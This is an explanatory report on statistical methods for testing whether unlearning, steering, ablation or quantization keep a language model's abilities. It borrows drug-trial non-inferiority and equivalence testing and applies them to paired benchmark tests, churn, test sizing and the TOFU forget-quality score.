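# Testing Whether Unlearning, Steering and Ablation Preserve a Model's Abilities

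## Testing whether an edited model keeps its abilities: the problem and the clinical method

A language model produces text piece by piece. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The model's weights are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every user. Its activations are intermediate values that the layers compute afresh for each text. Developers sometimes want to remove something from a trained model, such as a habit of flattering the user or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. They can do this by changing the weights or by interfering with the activations.

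Unlearning changes a model's weights by training it a little further on two collections of text. Training on the forget set pushes the model away from its old answers, while training on the retain set preserves them. Suppose a model can explain which growth medium suits a dangerous bacterium. The forget set would contain texts on culturing pathogens, and the retain set might contain ordinary biology. Afterwards, the model gives a useless reply about the growth medium but, the developer hopes, can still explain photosynthesis. Researchers also use the names "forget set" and "retain set" for the questions they later ask to test whether the targeted knowledge is gone and the rest is preserved.

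Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. To make a model flatter its users less, a developer can record the activations at one layer over a few hundred flattering answers and a few hundred plain ones, average each group, and subtract the plain average from the flattering one. The result is a direction in activation space that roughly represents flattery. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations at every step pushes the model toward plain answers, and a larger multiple has a stronger effect.

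Ablation switches off part of a model, which may be a single neuron, a larger component or a direction, by replacing its value with zero or with its average over ordinary text. For example, a researcher might set a neuron that is active mainly on French to zero and check whether the model still continues a French sentence in French. Developers compress a model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits, to make it cheaper rather than to remove an ability, but compression raises the same worry about damage. An edited model is a model after any of these changes, and the original model is the model before them.

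Developers usually make two claims about a model edited by unlearning, steering or ablation. They claim that the target ability, the knowledge or behaviour they set out to remove, is gone, and that the retained abilities, meaning everything else, are intact. Either claim can be true when the other is false, but they are easy to confuse because developers often support both with one table of scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), where one score fell and several did not. An edit can damage a model so badly that it loses all its knowledge, including what it knew about pathogens, or it can be so light that every general benchmark score holds steady but the dangerous knowledge comes back as soon as someone rewords the question.

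Both claims are hard to prove because they are claims that two models perform equally well. "Intact" means that the edited model does as well as the original. "Gone", defined precisely, means that the edited model does no better than a model that never had the ability. A lower score is evidence that the edit did something, but it doesn't show how much of the ability remains.

### What a non-significant result is worth

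Finding no statistically significant difference between two models' scores does not show that the models are equally good, though researchers commonly use it to support that claim. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models are equally good. The researcher then computes the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the researcher has failed to reject the null hypothesis, not that the true difference is zero. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, suggests that readers look for this mistake in their own papers by searching for "p > 0.05" and checking whether they concluded that there was "no effect".

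If a test has few enough questions, no two models can differ significantly on it. Suppose one model answers three out of three questions correctly and another answers none. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for counts this small, gives a p-value of 0.10, so the difference is not significant. Twenty questions are not much better. If the original model gets 16 right and the edited model gets 12, the loss is 20 percentage points, but the p-value is still about 0.16. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true losses compatible with the data, runs from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 48. A developer could truthfully report this as "no significant loss of ability". This is a poor standard of evidence, because asking fewer questions makes it easier to meet.

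A score that does not differ significantly from guessing also doesn't show that the target ability is gone. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25 percent on average. An edited model that gets 14 of 40 hazardous questions right, or 35 percent, does not differ significantly from that. But the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 20 to about 50 percent, and a model that retained the answers to a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would average 50 percent.

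Conversely, with enough questions, even a loss of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, and a developer would have to report damage that no user could notice.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, say the confusion arises because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference large enough to matter or that a small sample or noisy measurements hid one. They recommend equivalence testing, in which the researcher states how large a difference would matter and then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large. The usual procedure is TOST (two one-sided tests). According to the University of Oxford, psychology, medicine and drug regulation have adopted equivalence testing, but much of the life sciences still makes little use of it.

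### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Drug researchers came to the problem through ethics. Once doctors have a treatment that prevents deaths, nobody can decently give half the patients in a trial a placebo in order to test a newer drug. So researchers compare the new drug with the established one, the active control, and try to show that the new one is not materially worse. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) is the guidance of the US Food and Drug Administration on such trials. With C for the effect of the control drug, T for the effect of the test drug and M for the margin, the largest loss that will still count as acceptable, it has these hypotheses:

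- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M. The test drug is worse than the control by M or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: C − T < M. If the test drug is worse at all, it is worse by less than M.

For language models, C and T can be the benchmark accuracies of the original and the edited model. The researcher assumes that the edit caused unacceptable damage until the data contradict this, whereas in an ordinary significance test the starting assumption is that the accuracies are equal. If the test has too few questions to show anything, the damage is still presumed, so a developer gains nothing by asking fewer questions.

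In the equivalence version, the null hypothesis is that C and T differ by at least M in either direction, and the alternative is that they differ by less than M. To reject the null hypothesis, the researcher must reject both the hypothesis that the edited model is worse by M or more and the hypothesis that it is better by M or more, using a separate one-sided test for each. This procedure is called TOST (two one-sided tests).

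A one-sided test is normally enough for retained abilities, because it isn't a problem if the edited model improves at, say, arithmetic. The target ability is better suited to a two-sided test, because a model that scores far below chance on multiple-choice questions probably still has the knowledge. It needs some grasp of which answer is right to avoid it so reliably.

Suppose a developer decides before testing to accept a loss of at most 2 points after unlearning on a general-knowledge benchmark of 4,000 questions. The original model gets 3,200 right (80 percent) and the edited model gets 3,160 right (79 percent), a loss of 1 point. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points. (Both models answer the same questions, so a paired calculation would usually give a narrower interval.) The edited model fails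 the non-inferiority test because the upper end of the interval, 2.8, exceeds the margin of 2. In an ordinary significance test, the loss would not be statistically significant because the interval contains zero, and a developer who relied on that test would have reported that the model was undamaged.

If the same two percentages come from 16,000 questions, the interval shrinks to between 0.1 and 1.9 points. The edited model then passes both the non-inferiority test and the equivalence test, because the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. It is also significantly worse than the original, because the whole interval lies above zero. The developer has shown that there is a loss and that it is smaller than the loss declared tolerable. FDA includes such a case among its worked outcomes and counts it as showing non-inferiority. Another of its cases has an observed difference of zero but fails,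 because the interval is so wide that its upper end lies beyond the margin.

FDA's guidance is final, according to the agency's web page for it, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), but it does not bind drug companies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) intends to replace two older papers, from 2000 and 2005, with its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The draft was open for consultation from 13 November 2025 to 31 May 2026, and EMA does not appear to have adopted a final version. In August 2026 the agency's web page for it, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still listed its status as "Draft: consultation closed". EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists the guideline as an ongoing activity with no completion date. Anything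 taken from the European text is therefore provisional. Neither agency had language models in mind, so only their reasoning carries over.

### Which model is the placebo

The original model is the comparator, like the established drug in a clinical trial, and the edited model is the test treatment. A placebo looks like the drug but lacks the active ingredient, so its counterpart is a model that researchers know lacks the ability being tested. For a retained ability such as arithmetic, this might be a much smaller model or an early copy of the same model, saved before it could add. For the target ability, the natural choice is a never-trained reference model, a comparable model whose developers left out the training data behind that ability.

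A rule in US drug law explains why a third model is worth including. Under 21 CFR 314.126 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), a company that wants to show that two drugs are similar must assess whether its study could have detected a difference, because similarity "can mean either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". FDA's 2016 guidance quotes the rule and notes that the wording had been in place since 1985.

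The same ambiguity turns up with models. Suppose a developer reports that an unlearned model kept its knowledge of organic chemistry because it scored 26 percent on four-option questions both before and after the edit. Both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the test would have given the same result even if the unlearning had erased all the organic chemistry that a better test could have found. A placebo model that also scored 26 percent would have revealed the problem.

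EMA calls a trial with the new drug, the established drug and a placebo the best design scientifically, but concedes that it is often hard to justify to patients who could have had a treatment that works. Most of the apparatus of non-inferiority trials exists to make up for the missing placebo group with evidence from older trials. A developer who tests language models has no patients to protect, so the objection to including a third model, the counterpart of the placebo group, is the resources it requires. The third model takes some computing time, and may take much more for the target ability, since somebody has to train a model without the relevant data. The objection is weak for retained abilities, where a small public model will often do.

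A test of whether the target ability is gone uses the same models, but the edited model should now resemble the placebo (the never-trained model) rather than the original. The original model's score shows whether the test can detect the ability at all. If the original scores no better than the never-trained model on the hazardous questions, a low score from the edited model doesn't show that the edit removed the ability.

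The analogy is loose in places. Most non-inferiority trials aim to show what EMA calls absolute efficacy, meaning that the new drug beats a placebo, and they compare it with an established drug as an indirect way to show this. The claim that an edited model is intact is closer to relative efficacy, where the new treatment must not be worse than the old one by more than an acceptable amount. Meeting the standard for absolute efficacy would show only that the edited model still has some of the ability, which is not enough to call it intact.

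Another difference helps the developer. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, gives control groups one major purpose, which is to separate what the treatment caused from what would have happened anyway through the course of the disease or the patients' expectations. Trial designers divide patients at random because no patient can live through the same illness twice. A developer doesn't need random groups, because the original and edited models can be given the same question under the same conditions. Any people who grade the answers should still be blinded to which model wrote them.

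### The clinical terms

The margin is the largest acceptable loss, and the researcher has to set it before seeing the results. When a company tested the clot-dissolving drug reteplase against the older streptokinase, it had to rule out a rise in deaths of 1.05 percentage points, half of the benefit that earlier trials had reliably shown for streptokinase. The FDA distinguishes the entire effect of the control drug over placebo, M1, from the largest clinically acceptable loss, M2, and allows no margin larger than M1. The same limit matters for models. On a four-option benchmark, where guessing scores 25 percent, a margin of 2 points allows a model that originally scored 90 percent to lose about 3 percent of its score above guessing, and one that scored 27 percent to lose all of it. The invented result above would have passed at 4,000 questions with a margin of 3 points, so a developer who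 could choose the margin afterwards could have turned the failure into a success. The EMA strongly discourages setting margins after the fact, because nobody can show convincingly that the data did not influence the choice.

Assay sensitivity is a study's capacity to detect a difference if there is one. Trials in depression are the standard example of the problem. Even well-run ones often fail to separate an effective antidepressant from a placebo, so we may learn nothing about either of two antidepressants from a finding that they performed alike. Sloppy measurement blurs the difference between treatments, which can make a trial meant to show that a drug is better fail, but can make a non-inferiority trial appear to succeed. A language-model test can go wrong in the same way if the program that extracts the answers misreads half of them, or if a length limit cuts off both models' reasoning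 before they reach an answer, because both scores fall and the gap between them shrinks. EMA wants the check on assay sensitivity written into the trial protocol in advance. For comparisons of relative efficacy, it prefers sensitive, continuous measures to dividing patients into responders and non-responders. The probability that a model gives to the right answer is such a measure, and it can fall a long way before the answer changes from right to wrong.

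The constancy assumption is that what earlier studies showed about the comparator still holds under the conditions of the new study. For example, ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to diuretics and often digoxin. Beta blockers and spironolactone have since become standard too, and FDA says we do not know whether ACE inhibitors still have that effect when added to these drugs. A developer relies on constancy when copying the original model's score from a published table instead of running the model again. This is risky because a different prompt or scoring program can change a score by more than the edit did. Running both models side by side removes that risk. A developer also relies on constancy when the only evidence that a benchmark separates able models from unable ones comes from an older generation of models.

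An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the group they were assigned to, whatever happened afterwards, so a patient who stopped taking the new drug after a week still counts as a patient on it. For an edited model, this means counting every question in the test, including those on which the model refused, produced gibberish or never finished. This approach is cautious in a superiority trial, but the FDA warns that it may not be in a non-inferiority trial, because patients who abandon their treatments make the two groups more alike. Steering can dilute a loss in a similar way. If a method intervenes on only a fifth of the questions, the original model in effect answers the rest, and a 10-point loss on the steered questions becomes a 2-point loss overall.

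A per-protocol analysis counts only the cases in which the intervention went as planned. It would exclude a patient who stopped treatment after a week, and for a steered model it might exclude unreadable answers. Excluding those answers can make the method look much better than it is if steering makes answers unreadable mainly on hard questions. A per-protocol analysis and one that counts every case can lead to opposite conclusions from the same answers, and researchers disagree about which to use. In its draft, EMA advises against using per-protocol sets by default in primary and secondary analyses, and asks that the analysis normally include all randomised patients.

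An estimand is an exact statement of the quantity a study sets out to estimate. It specifies the population, treatments, variable, summary measure and handling of events that disturb the treatment. In a painkiller trial, for example, some patients will take an extra tablet of something else. The researchers can estimate either how much pain patients have when such tablets are allowed or how much they would have had without them. EMA points out that the first quantity can hide an inferior drug, because patients on the weaker drug may take extra tablets more often and so make up the difference. For a language model, "accuracy" alone is not an estimand. "The share of all 4,000 questions that the model answers correctly on its first attempt, with unreadable answers counted as wrong" comes much closer. Giving the edited model a second attempt whenever its first answer is unreadable could hide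 lost ability, just as the extra tablets can hide a weaker drug.

Even with an exact estimand, a developer can run many benchmarks and decide afterwards which to report. Suppose an edit lowers the score on each of twenty benchmarks by exactly the margin, so the model should fail them all. With 95 percent intervals, each benchmark has a 2.5 percent chance of a false pass, and if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. FDA warns against using ordinary 95 percent intervals across many endpoints for this reason, and suggests wider ones. If the developer commits beforehand to calling the model intact only when all twenty pass, the intervals don't need to be wider, because the chance of wrongly calling it intact stays at 2.5 percent or below. However, an undamaged model can then fail through bad luck on a single small benchmark.

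## Compressed models described as near-lossless

Developers usually compress a language model by quantization, storing each weight, and sometimes each activation, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. They then claim, as developers do after unlearning, that the model can still do everything it could do before. The usual phrases are "near-lossless" and "negligible degradation". Compression is the simpler case because no ability is meant to be removed, so any loss counts as damage. Researchers have also worked out the statistics more fully for compression than for unlearning or steering.

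### Level scores, different answers

The evidence that a compressed model is near-lossless is normally a pair of benchmark scores that lie close together. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the individual answers of models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with those of quantized copies. In their summary of six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They call these changes flips. The share of test items that flip is the churn of an edit. A change from one wrong answer to another does not count as a flip.

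Compression corrects about as many wrong answers as it spoils right ones, even though, on a four-option question, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has roughly one chance in three of becoming right. This happens because the model is less confident in its wrong answers, so small rounding errors change them more easily. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of this model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

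If the model is right on 60 percent of the questions, 3.0 percent of all questions go from right to wrong, and a wrong answer changes on another 5.3 percent. If two in five of those changes are to the correct option, 2.1 percent of all questions go from wrong to right. The score then falls by 0.9 points, and the churn, the share of questions that switch between right and wrong, is 5.1 percent.

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, hides changes in the same way. It depends only on the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens in a text, so it stays the same if compression raises some log-probabilities and lowers others by the same total amount.

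Dutta and colleagues argue that churn matters even when the score holds, because a compressed model is supposed to imitate the original and not merely match its score. They also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations, and the models with many flips did markedly worse. This is a reason to doubt that multiple-choice scores reflect everything else a model does. But churn is not itself a loss of ability. A model that loses five correct answers and gains five others is as accurate as before, so by this report's definition of "intact", that part of the claim holds. Churn is more important for testing the claim, because it determines how precisely a benchmark can compare the two models.

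### A test built on disagreements

When two models answer the same N questions, each question falls into one of four cells.

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited model right** | d | c |
| **Edited model wrong** | b | a |

The original's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the edited model's is (c + d)/N. Subtracting the second from the first cancels d, so the loss is (b − c)/N. Churn is (b + c)/N. The questions on which the models agree carry no information about which is better.

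Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use this table for a test of damage, refining one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The number of losses b then follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses, and the p-value is the probability of at least b heads:

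p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k disagreements out of b + c. The test is one-sided because only losses count against the edited model. It is exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximating it.

In the earlier example, the original model got 16 of 20 questions right and the edited model got 12. The p-value is 0.06 if the edited model lost four correct answers and gained none, but 0.19 if it lost eight and gained four. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't calculate the p-value from the scores alone.

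Kübler and colleagues ran their test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One edit used 8-bit numbers for attention (the step in which the model relates each piece of text to earlier ones) and for the stored values that attention draws on. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, from about 42.4 to 41.6 percent. The original model got 1,241 questions right that the edited model got wrong, and the edited model got 1,042 right that the original got wrong, which gives a p-value of 1.69e-05. If the researchers had treated the two scores as independent, the 95 percent interval for the loss would have been −0.07 to 1.65 points, and they could not have ruled out a loss of zero.

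Pairing helps this much because the two models mostly agree. When their accuracies are nearly equal, the variance of the measured accuracy loss is close to churn/N, compared with 2p(1 − p)/N for two independent tests at accuracy p. At 50 percent accuracy and 10 percent churn, pairing cuts the variance to a fifth.

Pooling all the questions can hide a loss concentrated in one benchmark, though. A version with 8-bit weights, one of the milder edits, lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave p = 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. A second test, which examines the worst benchmark and corrects for having selected it, gave p = 0.014. Kübler and colleagues run both tests and a third that combines the p-values from each benchmark, and they report a loss if any of the three results is below 0.05. In theory, that rule could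 triple the false alarm rate to 15 percent, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. Evaluations of unlearned models should include something like the second test, because a pooled score could easily hide damage to subjects close to the forget set.

Their objection to Dutta and colleagues is that flips also happen in an unedited model. Computers round numbers at every step, and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and software. Rerunning the original Llama model flipped 1.3 percent of the answers. Three other changes that should make no difference, such as moving to an older type of chip, flipped 2.4 to 2.8 percent. In the rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from a mathematics benchmark on which the model writes out a solution, so one early difference can alter everything after it.

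Churn alone can't test for damage, because there is no natural level of churn for an undamaged model. Such a model should, however, have equal numbers of losses and gains. I would not go as far as Kübler and colleagues, who treat flips as mostly a distraction.

A developer can rerun the original model to see how many answers change without any edit. If a rerun flips 1 percent of the answers and the edit flips 13 percent, the edit has changed the model's behavior, even if it has not made the model worse.

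### Detecting a loss and certifying its absence

McNemar's test, like any test for a difference, can detect a loss but cannot show that there is none. That requires a margin and a confidence interval. The same table of disagreements gives the interval, which is the measured loss plus or minus 1.96 times √(b + c)/N. Here are four of the runs by Kübler and colleagues, with intervals calculated from their counts.

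| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Lost / gained | Churn | Loss in points | p (pooled) | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 / 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 1,095 / 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 | −0.41 to 0.32 |
| 8-bit attention and stored values | 1,241 / 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.42 to 1.16 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 / 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.29 to 2.17 |

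The FP8 version passes with margins of 2 points, 1 point and half a point. The version with 8-bit attention fails at 1 point but passes at 2, even though it is certainly worse than the original. The 4-bit version fails at both, although its measured loss is within the 2 points that Dutta and colleagues called negligible. The second and third versions have almost the same churn, but only one of them lost accuracy.

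Whether the model passes also depends on churn in the invented example from the first section. That model dropped from 80 to 79 percent on 4,000 questions and failed a 2-point margin because the calculation treated the answers as independent. With 5 percent churn, the paired interval for the drop runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the model passes. With 14 percent churn, the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the model fails.

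### Churn in the public record

A developer who wants to know how many questions to use therefore needs to estimate the churn beforehand. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 paired comparisons from public records of individual answers, each matching a compressed model with its original on one task. The median churn was 12.0 percent, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

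The factor of five depends partly on test size. If two models are equally accurate, the net change shrinks as the test grows, but churn does not. At 12 percent churn, such models would typically differ by about 2.3 points on 100 questions and 0.23 points on 10,000, so churn would be about 5 times the net change on the smaller test and 50 times on the larger. Many of the tests in Singh's comparisons are small, because 1,311 of the comparisons come from MMLU, with each subject counted separately. Exact ties are also fairly common on small tests. None of this undermines the basic finding that a small net change is a poor guide to how many answers changed.

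The records also show that an ordinary evaluation seldom settles whether a compressed model performs as well as the original. Among 1,398 comparisons of models compressed by hobbyists and others, mostly in the style of 2023, Singh could certify 4.9 percent as equivalent within 2 points and detect a difference in 26.5 percent. Among 309 comparisons of newer compressed models from one company, he could certify 17.2 percent as equivalent and detect a difference in 6.1 percent. More than two thirds of each group fit neither category.

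### How many questions a claim needs

Singh gives a formula for planning a test large enough to certify a model. It follows from the paired interval. Let s be the standard error of the loss, which is √(churn/n) for n questions, and let m be the margin. With a 5 percent risk of passing a model that has lost m, the model passes if its measured loss plus 1.6449s is below m. If the true loss is zero, the measured loss comes out below 0.8416s in 80 percent of tests. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the margin must therefore cover both terms:

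n = churn × ((1.6449 + 0.8416) / m)²

The median churn on MMLU was 0.14. With that churn, the formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points (0.02) and 8,656 for a margin of 1 point, because halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would have required 7,727 questions at 2 points, so pairing them reduces the number by more than two thirds.

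Singh presents these figures as the requirement for a two-sided equivalence test, but they are too low for that. The derivation above accounts for only one kind of failure, a measured loss that is too large, while an equivalence test also fails if the measured gain is too large. With 2,164 questions and no true difference, each kind of failure happens 20 percent of the time, so the chance of passing is 60 percent, not 80. In the appendix on the method, Singh rightly defends the first number, 1.6449, on the ground that each of the two tests has its own 5 percent error rate, but does not address the second, 0.8416. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the standard formula for a true difference of zero, which splits the risk of failure between the two sides. This replaces 0.8416 with 1.2816 and raises the requirement to 2,998 questions.

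The mistake hurts the developer, because a perfectly good model fails four times in ten. A model that has really lost 2 points still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, whatever the size of the test. Singh's figures are correct for the usual claim about retained abilities, that the edited model is worse by no more than the margin.

European drug regulators conventionally use a two-sided 95 percent interval for non-inferiority, which is stricter than the 90 percent interval implied by the calculation above. Using the 95 percent interval means replacing 1.6449 with 1.9600 in the formula. In simulations in *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin*, the risk of a false pass with this interval was about 2.5 percent.

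| Test, at 14% churn and 80% power | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, 90% interval | 2,164 | 8,656 |
| Equivalence, 90% interval | 2,998 | 11,990 |
| Non-inferiority, 95% interval | 2,748 | 10,989 |
| Equivalence, 95% interval | 3,678 | 14,711 |

The full MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, which is enough for every case here except the strictest test at a 1-point margin. A developer who runs all of MMLU therefore has little reason not to declare a margin.

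All these numbers hold only if the edit did no harm. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, only 1 point of the margin remains, and the first entry in the table rises from 2,164 questions to about 8,656. Higher churn also increases the number of questions needed. A quarter of Singh's MMLU comparisons had churn of 25.9 percent or more, which requires at least 4,005 questions at a 2-point margin.

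Singh also argues that a benchmark's difficulty has little effect on churn, since GPQA is harder than MMLU but had a median churn of only 4.8 percent and needs 749 questions. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the MMLU results all come from the older collection of compressed models and the GPQA results from the newer one, so the gap partly reflects gentler compression in the newer collection. When Kübler and colleagues tested the same 4-bit model on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, churn was 7.6 and 10.3 percent, a much smaller gap. Testing models compressed with modern methods may well take fewer MMLU questions than the table suggests.

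### What developers report

Singh then checked 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards (the documentation released with a model) and software vendors' pages. None had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that the developer had measured afterwards. None of the sources included the individual answers for the tasks behind its claim, though three included answers for other tasks.

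Most of the tests were large enough. Five claims did not give enough information for a calculation or used a measure that the formula does not cover. Ten of the other eleven had enough questions for a 2-point margin, with or without the correction for two-sided equivalence. The exception, from the paper that introduced the widely used quantization method GPTQ, had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010. That result depends on a guess about churn, which the paper did not report.

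For a time, Singh's audit treated the largest difference each source had measured as the margin that source had claimed. The number of tests judged inadequate rose from one to five, then settled at four. Singh published the count of four but withdrew it after ten days, because the measured differences were results that nobody had adopted as standards.

Sixteen claims are too few to characterise the field. Singh did the extraction with two language-model sessions and reconciled the results by hand, and no second person checked it. Still, a review in medicine found a similar pattern. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues reviewed 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67 percent, the claim rested on a non-significant difference, and only 23 percent used an appropriate test with a boundary set in advance.

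Singh compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing a different sample from the same source changed which method scored higher. Showing that one compressed model keeps its abilities therefore doesn't show that the next model produced by the same method will. Unlearning and steering also depend on samples of text, so the same caution applies to them until somebody has tested several runs.

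Singh proposes that anyone who calls a compressed model equivalent should do five things:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net change.
4. State how many questions the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the result for each question.

The margin and the individual results matter most. A test can't be passed or failed without a margin, and the individual results let anyone calculate the churn and repeat the test with a different margin. The recommended test size is useful for planning, but if the whole interval lies inside the margin, the claim holds even when the test was smaller than recommended. The developer should also choose the scoring program before testing, because changing the rule for extracting answers moved one unedited model's score from 23 to 57 percent.

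The churn figures are specific to compression, although the five lines are not. Singh's records include no unlearned, steered or ablated models, and an edit meant to suppress part of a model's knowledge may flip far more answers than rounding does. A developer who used the 14 percent figure to size a test of an unlearned model could make the test much too small. It is safer to run both models on a few hundred questions first, measure the churn, and size the real test from that.

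## The TOFU benchmark and its forget quality score

Unlike compression, unlearning requires a developer to also show that the targeted information is gone, which calls for a reference model that was never trained on it. Such a model is usually hard to get, because a fact can appear in any number of training documents. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by inventing the facts.

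TOFU uses 4,000 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4, 20 about each of 200 fictional authors. It fine-tunes existing models on these pairs, which means training them a little further. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, from 0.36 to 0.98.

The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data, or 40, 200 or 400 questions. The reference model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Producing it takes one short training run, whereas a reference model for hazardous knowledge learned in main training takes far more compute.

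### From wrong answers to a p-value

Fine-tuning makes the exact wording of a training answer unusually probable, and a model can lose that wording but keep the fact. Maini and colleagues therefore score each question with a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong answer puts "Romance" in its place. The truth ratio is

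R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over the wrong answers) / P(paraphrase)^(1/length)

The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token (piece of text), so that long answers do not score lower just because they are long. If the typical probability is 0.60 for the paraphrase and 0.15 for the wrong answers, R is 0.25, and the model has evidently learned the genre. For a model that was never trained on text about Montenegro, R will usually be nearer to 1, but not exactly 1, because some wrong answers sound more plausible than the truth. The benchmark needs the reference model because no fixed value of R means "forgotten".

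The forget quality score then takes four steps:

1. Compute R for every forget-set question, once with the edited model and once with the reference.
2. For each possible value of R, find the share of questions at or below it in each model.
3. Take the largest gap between the two shares. This is the distance D of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
4. Convert D and the number of questions into a p-value.

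The p-value is the forget quality score. Maini and colleagues interpret a high p-value as "strong forgetting". The usual pass mark is 0.05, although the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares methods against 0.1.

The null hypothesis is that the edited model matches the reference, and the edited model passes when the test fails to reject that hypothesis. This treats a failure to detect a difference as evidence of similarity, a mistake that equivalence testing is designed to prevent. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) called one edited model with a p-value of 0.121 statistically similar to the reference. That p-value shows only that a test on 400 questions did not detect a difference at the 5 percent level.

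### Fewer questions, better scores

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the score, a p-value, as approximately 2·exp(−n·D²), where n is the number of questions per model and D is the distance between the two models. If D is 0.12, the two shares differ by 12 percentage points at some value of the truth ratio. D is an effect size, so asking more questions measures it more precisely but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, except that small samples bias it upward. The p-value depends on both D and n, so the same distance can pass or fail depending on the number of questions.

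| | 1% set (40 questions) | 5% set (200) | 10% set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which p = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| p-value if D is about 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| Base model against the reference: p-value | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Base model against the reference: D, worked back from p | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.13 |

An edited model at a distance of 0.12 passes comfortably with 40 questions, passes with 200 and fails with 400.

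The last two rows come from a sanity check by Maini and colleagues. They compared the reference with the base model, which had not been trained on any of the invented authors, and expected high p-values. They concluded that the test could not distinguish the two models on the forget set, but two of their three p-values are below 0.05. The base model passes only on the smallest set, where its measured distance from the reference is the largest. It has also never been trained on this style of question and answer, so its probabilities differ from the reference's for reasons unrelated to the forgotten facts. The score therefore can't prove that knowledge remains or that it has gone.

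The effect of n is clearest in models that have not undergone unlearning. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports the negative logarithm of the score as 2.9, 12.2 and 20.8 on the three sets, from smallest to largest. If these are base-10 logarithms, the p-value falls by about 18 orders of magnitude, while the distance it is computed from shrinks only a little, from roughly 0.43 to 0.38 to 0.35.

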